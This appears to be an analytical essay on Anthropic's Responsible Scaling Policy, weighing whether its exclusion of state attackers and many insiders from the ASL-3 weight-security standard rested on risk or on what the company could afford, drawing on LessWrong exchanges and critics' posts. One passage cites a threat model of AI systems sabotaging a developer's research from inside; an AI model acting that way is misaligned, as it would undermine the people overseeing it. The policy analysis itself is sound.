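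That verdict is surprising, because the 2023 version had called for some defence against states. The participants had also noticed the standard. One suspected that Anthropic would not stick to its original security commitments and asked whether they had changed. Another compared the old and new texts and complained that the new one was too vague to bind a developer who didn't share Anthropic's worries, but later withdrew the complaint and agreed with a reply that the new text was clearer about what Anthropic had to defend against. The list of included and excluded attackers, which is an evasion according to the charge, struck these readers as an improvement. They objected even to the word "routinely" in the rules on testing, but not to the exclusion of states. This suggests that the risk argument looked reasonable to informed outsiders at the time, though they could not know whether it was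 Anthropic's real reason.

In the same discussion, some participants wanted outside auditors to check Anthropic's compliance. An Anthropic employee answered that nobody could currently perform such an audit, and called it "a fabricated option rather than lack of ambition". Someone from METR replied that this would leave a misleading impression, because companies' unwillingness to share access was a bigger obstacle than METR's limited capacity. METR could contest the claim because it was the supposed auditor, but few people outside intelligence agencies are in a position to disagree when a company says it can't stop a state.

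Later critics mostly wrote about broken promises. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a May 2025 article in the newsletter Obsolete, reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to define ASL-4 before it had an ASL-3 model. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The complaint is about a missing definition, and the article's evidence doesn't show that Anthropic misstated its reasons for a decision.

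In *Claude 4 You*, published in May 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, praised Anthropic for activating ASL-3 without waiting for conclusive evidence. He was much harsher about the 2026 rewrite in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that the old safety levels were valuable to outsiders because they obliged Anthropic to do what it had promised, even if this proved expensive, or else "admit they didn't do it". He thought the new policy contained almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models and relied on readers' trust.

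thezvi nevertheless accepted Anthropic's argument that the risk from ordinary biological weapons was low for the time being. An attacker would have to get past the safeguards and the monitoring, and few people seem to want to try. He was less comfortable about theft. Nobody had reported a serious attempt to steal model weights, but he worried that capable thieves might be saving a trick that works only once, or might have stolen weights already and kept quiet. This is a doubt about how good the evidence of low risk is. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of using that evidence as cover for something else.

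The most detailed complaint about feasibility is a comment under Karnofsky's 2026 post. The commenter says Anthropic's employees repeatedly told him that the policy was a firm commitment, so he considers the rewrite a broken promise. He also says he had told them for years that no AI company could secure itself against state hackers, and that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 requirements before it had to meet them. By his account, nearly everyone he spoke to at Anthropic dismissed this and said the company was on track.

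The commenter accuses Anthropic of overconfidence, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of concealment. If employees sincerely believed they could stop states, they had no practical reason to leave states out of ASL-3. His memories, if accurate, are therefore some evidence that Anthropic meant its risk argument. They are weak evidence about the people who drafted the clause, because those people may have known more about security than the colleagues he met at events, and because most of the conversations were about ASL-4.

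One employee replied to the commenter that the earlier policy had stated clearly when Anthropic would pause, and that Anthropic had since changed the policy. The commenter answered that a commitment a company can change at any time is not a commitment. They disagreed about what counts as a commitment, and either could be right regardless of why Anthropic excluded state attackers.

### The May 2025 amendment

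Anthropic's October 2024 standard covered its employees, and a footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On May 14, 2025, Anthropic rewrote the footnote to exclude all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders.

The definition of a "sophisticated" insider depends on access, not skill. It includes anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. The standard excludes sophisticated insiders, so it does not cover a new engineer who may ask for access. It still covers a brilliant programmer without either kind of access, who counts as a "basic" insider.

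Anthropic described the change in its public log as "a minor revision, amending a footnote". Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 and announced that the ASL-3 protections were in place.

The policy's list of changes gives a reason for each of the two capability thresholds that required the standard. For biological and similar weapons, Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and that the fairly small number of employees able to steal the model did not affect the risk much. For AI research, it was worried about AI systems sabotaging the company's work from inside, which generally doesn't require stealing weights.

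The first reason is plausible but incomplete. Theft could be a large danger even if jailbreaks are a larger one. And if only a few employees could steal the model, any one of them could still pass it on to everybody. The number of employees matters only because it affects how likely a theft is.

The second reason also counts against the protection that Anthropic did require. Anthropic required a standard against theft by employees and criminal gangs at the AI-research threshold, but it had little need for one if the danger there did not depend on theft.

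Anthropic cites no new discovery for either reason, and it could have made both arguments in October 2024, when it wrote the narrower exception. Something else must have prompted the change in May, and the most obvious candidate is that Anthropic was about to certify that it met the standard. Anthropic says it had begun putting ASL-3 in place in anticipation of future models. Since it changed the requirement in the last fortnight, after months of preparation, it had probably learned how hard the requirement was to meet, or at least how unclear it was.

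### Greenblatt's criticism

The day after the launch, Greenblatt (2024) accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute so you can meet requirements" in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts he had started a year earlier. He was explicitly charging that Anthropic had set the requirement to match what it could achieve. He also called the official justification "dubious".

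His main evidence was the timing. He asked why Anthropic would change the old requirement if its security already met it, and he took the change as a sign that the company had been out of compliance before May 14. He admitted that Anthropic might have met the old requirement with temporary measures that were too costly to keep up, or that a late check might have revealed a weakness that it covered with stopgaps. Anthropic might also have decided only after amending the policy that the model needed ASL-3, though he hoped not, since that would have left barely a week before the release.

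"Quietly" is a little unfair, because Anthropic published the amendment, its reasons and a marked-up copy of the text, and Greenblatt gave it credit for doing so. But a reader who saw only the words "minor revision" would not have guessed how many people the change might affect. Greenblatt thought it might be a high fraction of the staff, though he could not tell because the policy doesn't explain what counts as a system that processes weights.

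He also disputed the reasoning about risk, arguing that a model stolen for its commercial value could spread to people who want weapons. He doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organised crime while its standard left out so many of its own people, because protection against organised crime overlaps with protection against insiders. He added that employees who know the systems are good judges of how safe the weights are, and that a standard that ignores them makes it harder for them to complain when security is poor.

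His best argument also applies to state attackers. ASL-3 has to be good enough for every model between its threshold and the next one. So to exclude an attacker on grounds of risk, Anthropic has to show that the attacker would gain little from the most capable model ASL-3 will protect, but Anthropic's arguments about novices concern the least capable models in that range.

Greenblatt did not think Claude Opus 4 posed an extreme danger. He guessed that current models with no safeguards would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year, and he thought a temporary lapse in security for Opus 4 did not matter much. He was also somewhat sympathetic to the view that weight security matters little for biological weapons at this level. Greenblatt, who made the charge most directly, therefore partly accepted Anthropic's risk argument in the case where Anthropic relied on it most.

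A more cynical reader on LessWrong wrote that whenever such a policy gets in the way of a release, the company will revise the policy or the tests. Another participant answered that Anthropic's employees did not regard the policy as public relations. The first reader replied that it could still work as public relations even if nobody intended it to.

In Greenblatt's thread, Owen Cotton-Barratt offered an innocent explanation for the late change. When nobody understands a risk well in advance, a company may learn more as the decision approaches and reasonably conclude that a lower requirement is enough. He admitted that outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this from a company's judgment becoming biased. Greenblatt replied that people can press for better policies only if they have time to read them before they apply. He thought a late weakening should count as somewhat bad by default,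 particularly without a satisfactory explanation, and Anthropic had not explained its timing. Cotton-Barratt largely accepted this and suggested a period for public comment before changes take effect.

Karnofsky later said it was unrealistic to protect the weights against skilled employees with access to them, which supports a milder version of Greenblatt's suspicion. The amendment may have settled a real disagreement among staff about what the old text meant, but Anthropic chose the reading it could meet. Feasibility therefore very probably influenced the amendment, even though Anthropic mentioned only risk.

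### Who counts as an insider

The amended footnote caused another argument later in 2025. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, also on LessWrong, discussed whether "insiders" includes staff at the other companies that run some of the computers on which customers use Claude. Its author thought it did not, which would mean Anthropic still had to be highly protected against those staff under the category of corporate espionage. He thought Anthropic probably lacked that protection.

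An Anthropic employee replied that "insider" naturally includes people at partner companies who have authorized access. The critic had discussed the policy with five to fifteen people, and none of them read it that way. He estimated that the employee's reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, but he and the others had expected 50 to 100.

The size of the group matters because Anthropic excluded insiders on the grounds that they were few. Suppose each insider independently has a one-in-ten-thousand chance (an invented figure) of stealing the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is under 1% with 75 people but about 22% with 2,500, so an argument for excluding the smaller group may not justify excluding the larger one.

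The employee then narrowed the claim, explaining that Anthropic did have to stop partner staff who lacked authorized access to the weights. The employee had the impression that Anthropic met this standard, but was not responsible for that judgment and did not know every detail. The critic still doubted that Anthropic met it, and they did not discuss it further.

The part of the exchange most relevant to the charge is the employee's explanation of why people with authorized access belong in one category. The employee wrote that they are all hard to guard against for the same reason, and that guarding against them would add relatively little because a company already has its own reasons to keep such people few and vetted. This explanation combines an argument from difficulty with an argument from risk, while Anthropic's policy gives only the argument from risk. The employee may not have been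 describing what the drafters had in mind in May, but evidently someone close to the policy found it natural to think of both together.

The employee also said that the main worry at this level was individuals and small groups of terrorists, and that security able to stop most opportunistic attackers was enough. The critic called that reasonable but thought the policy didn't communicate it well. The standard lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers it will stop, which goes beyond stopping most opportunistic attackers.

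### One standard for two dangers

Anthropic required the ASL-3 Security Standard at two thresholds, but its reason for excluding states fits one much better than the other. The second threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The clause that excludes states doesn't distinguish between the two thresholds.

A state that already has experts may learn little about virology from a model, but it may still gain a great deal from a model that can do a junior researcher's job. A state that employs a thousand AI researchers could still use the labor of ten thousand more, even if no copy of the model knows anything its own people don't. Having its own experts might even help it use that labor well.

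Anthropic planned to protect models against states at a higher threshold, AI R&D-5, but this required AI progress to roughly double its recent pace. A model could fall well short of that and still be very useful to a rival country's AI program. Greenblatt guessed that a model just above AI R&D-4 would make AI research about 1.5 times as fast, and he feared that Anthropic might not require stronger security until the speedup was closer to 5 times, partly because of delays in measuring it. He thought AI R&D-4 should already have triggered ASL-4 security.

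By early 2026 the problem had become practical, with Anthropic reporting that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached the AI-research threshold.

A security line based on risk should fall in different places for different dangers, unless they happen to require the same protection. Anthropic drew one line for two quite different dangers, biological weapons and AI research. One set of controls is easier for a company to run than two, and nobody could expect a separate security standard for every threat, but these are practical reasons rather than findings about risk. The charge is stronger for AI research than for biological weapons, because the published explanation about uplift was weak there from the beginning.

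### Whether the line followed danger or cost

Four moments in the record help to show whether Anthropic's line moved with the danger or with the difficulty of protection.

| When | Danger | Difficulty of protection | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | No model yet needed ASL-3 | No known change | Excluded targeted state attacks |
| May 2025 | First model that might pass the biological threshold | Anthropic had to certify that it met the standard | Excluded more insiders |
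| February 2026 | Leaders thought models might help state programs within two years | Anthropic doubted that it could protect such models alone | Dropped the plan to cover states at the next level |
| June 2026 | A model could significantly help well-resourced attackers | Security against states remained unfinished | Kept the exclusion |

Anthropic did not extend the standard to more attackers at any of these moments, although the danger rose over the period. In May 2025 and February 2026, it reduced what it required or planned to require just before the requirement would have become expensive. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if the charge were true.

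The two clearest cases, however, are about employees and ASL-4. Anthropic excluded states from ASL-3 in October 2024, when neither the danger nor the difficulty had visibly changed, so neither explains the decision. The exclusion was still in place in June 2026, so greater danger alone was not enough to end it. By then Anthropic had also changed its argument about risk, which is grounds for suspicion because the conclusion stayed the same. But that change came 20 months after the original decision, so it can't show what the drafters were thinking.

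Protection against states is still expensive, so we don't know whether Anthropic would include them if it became cheap. The closest available evidence is Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. For models that help novices make known weapons, these keep much the same limit on which attackers developers must protect against. For models that can automate AI research, thezvi notes, Anthropic wants developers to show that even malicious employees with maximum access couldn't cause catastrophic new harm. The recommendations therefore become stricter about both employees and states as the danger grows.

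Anthropic has based its view of what safety requires largely on the level of danger, but it has based its promises about its own conduct on what it expected to be able to do. The 2026 policy says this openly, whereas in May 2025 readers had to infer it from the dates.

### Two reasons at once

If states really would have gained little from a model at the biological threshold, Anthropic did not have to add that it would also have struggled to stop them. A shop that closes on Sundays because few customers come may also have no staff who want to work that day. A sign that mentions only the customers is still true, and hardly anyone would call it deceptive.

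This is the most plausible innocent reading of the 2024 clause, and it is consistent with informed critics not challenging the risk argument. Nothing Anthropic or its critics have published shows which reason came first for the drafters, and they may never have had to choose between the two.

The comparison with the shop fails in one respect. The owner can count his customers, and the number doesn't depend on whether he has staff. Anthropic had to judge from uncertain evidence how much states would gain, and Karnofsky's "distortive pressures" could affect such a judgment. When an unstated reason gives people a motive to believe the stated one, leaving it out of the policy hides a possible source of bias. This matters even if Anthropic didn't lie, because a reader who knew of the difficulty would have examined the risk argument more carefully.

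The innocent reading, that risk and feasibility were each sufficient reason for the exclusion, is also less convincing for employees than for states. In October 2024, Anthropic evidently thought the risk argument justified excluding only a narrow group of insiders, yet it widened that group seven months later without new evidence about risk. The innocent reading might explain the final scope of the exclusion, but not why Anthropic changed it that week.

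### Why the label matters

Someone who reads that states would gain little from stealing a model may think a theft by a state would be only a commercial loss. This matters most when the reader could help prevent the theft. An intelligence agency that believes a model is of little use to its adversaries has no particular reason to help guard it. But if the agency learns that the model is useful and the company can't protect it, it has a good reason to offer warnings, testing or staff vetting.

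Regulators face a further problem because Anthropic designed its policy for others to copy. It called its approach "exportable" and hoped to set an industry standard and inform regulation. A lawmaker who copies a security requirement can assume that meeting it makes the remaining danger acceptable only if the requirement was based on risk. If it was based on what one company could manage in 2025, a richer company or one with government help might reasonably have to do more. The lawmaker may also apply the requirement to a danger that the original argument didn't fit. A law that required ASL-3 security for models that automate AI research, on the grounds that states gain little from them, would rely on the weakest part of Anthropic's reasoning.

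The reason for a limit also determines who should review it and when. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. If states are excluded because they would gain little from the weights, the people who test what models can do for expert teams should reconsider the exclusion with each more capable model. If states are excluded because nobody can stop them, security engineers should reconsider it when a new kind of chip or a working isolated network becomes available. A company that gives the wrong reason may carefully check the wrong evidence and miss the changes that matter.

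Giving both reasons would take a developer little effort. thezvi has proposed that Anthropic's Risk Reports include a section called "Risks Not Considered", with a sentence or two on why each danger was left out. In a similar entry for excluded attackers, a developer could state how much they would gain from the model, whether it thinks it could stop them, and which of these would have to change before it covered them. If Anthropic had written such an entry in May 2025, it would also have had to explain why the footnote changed eight days before the launch.
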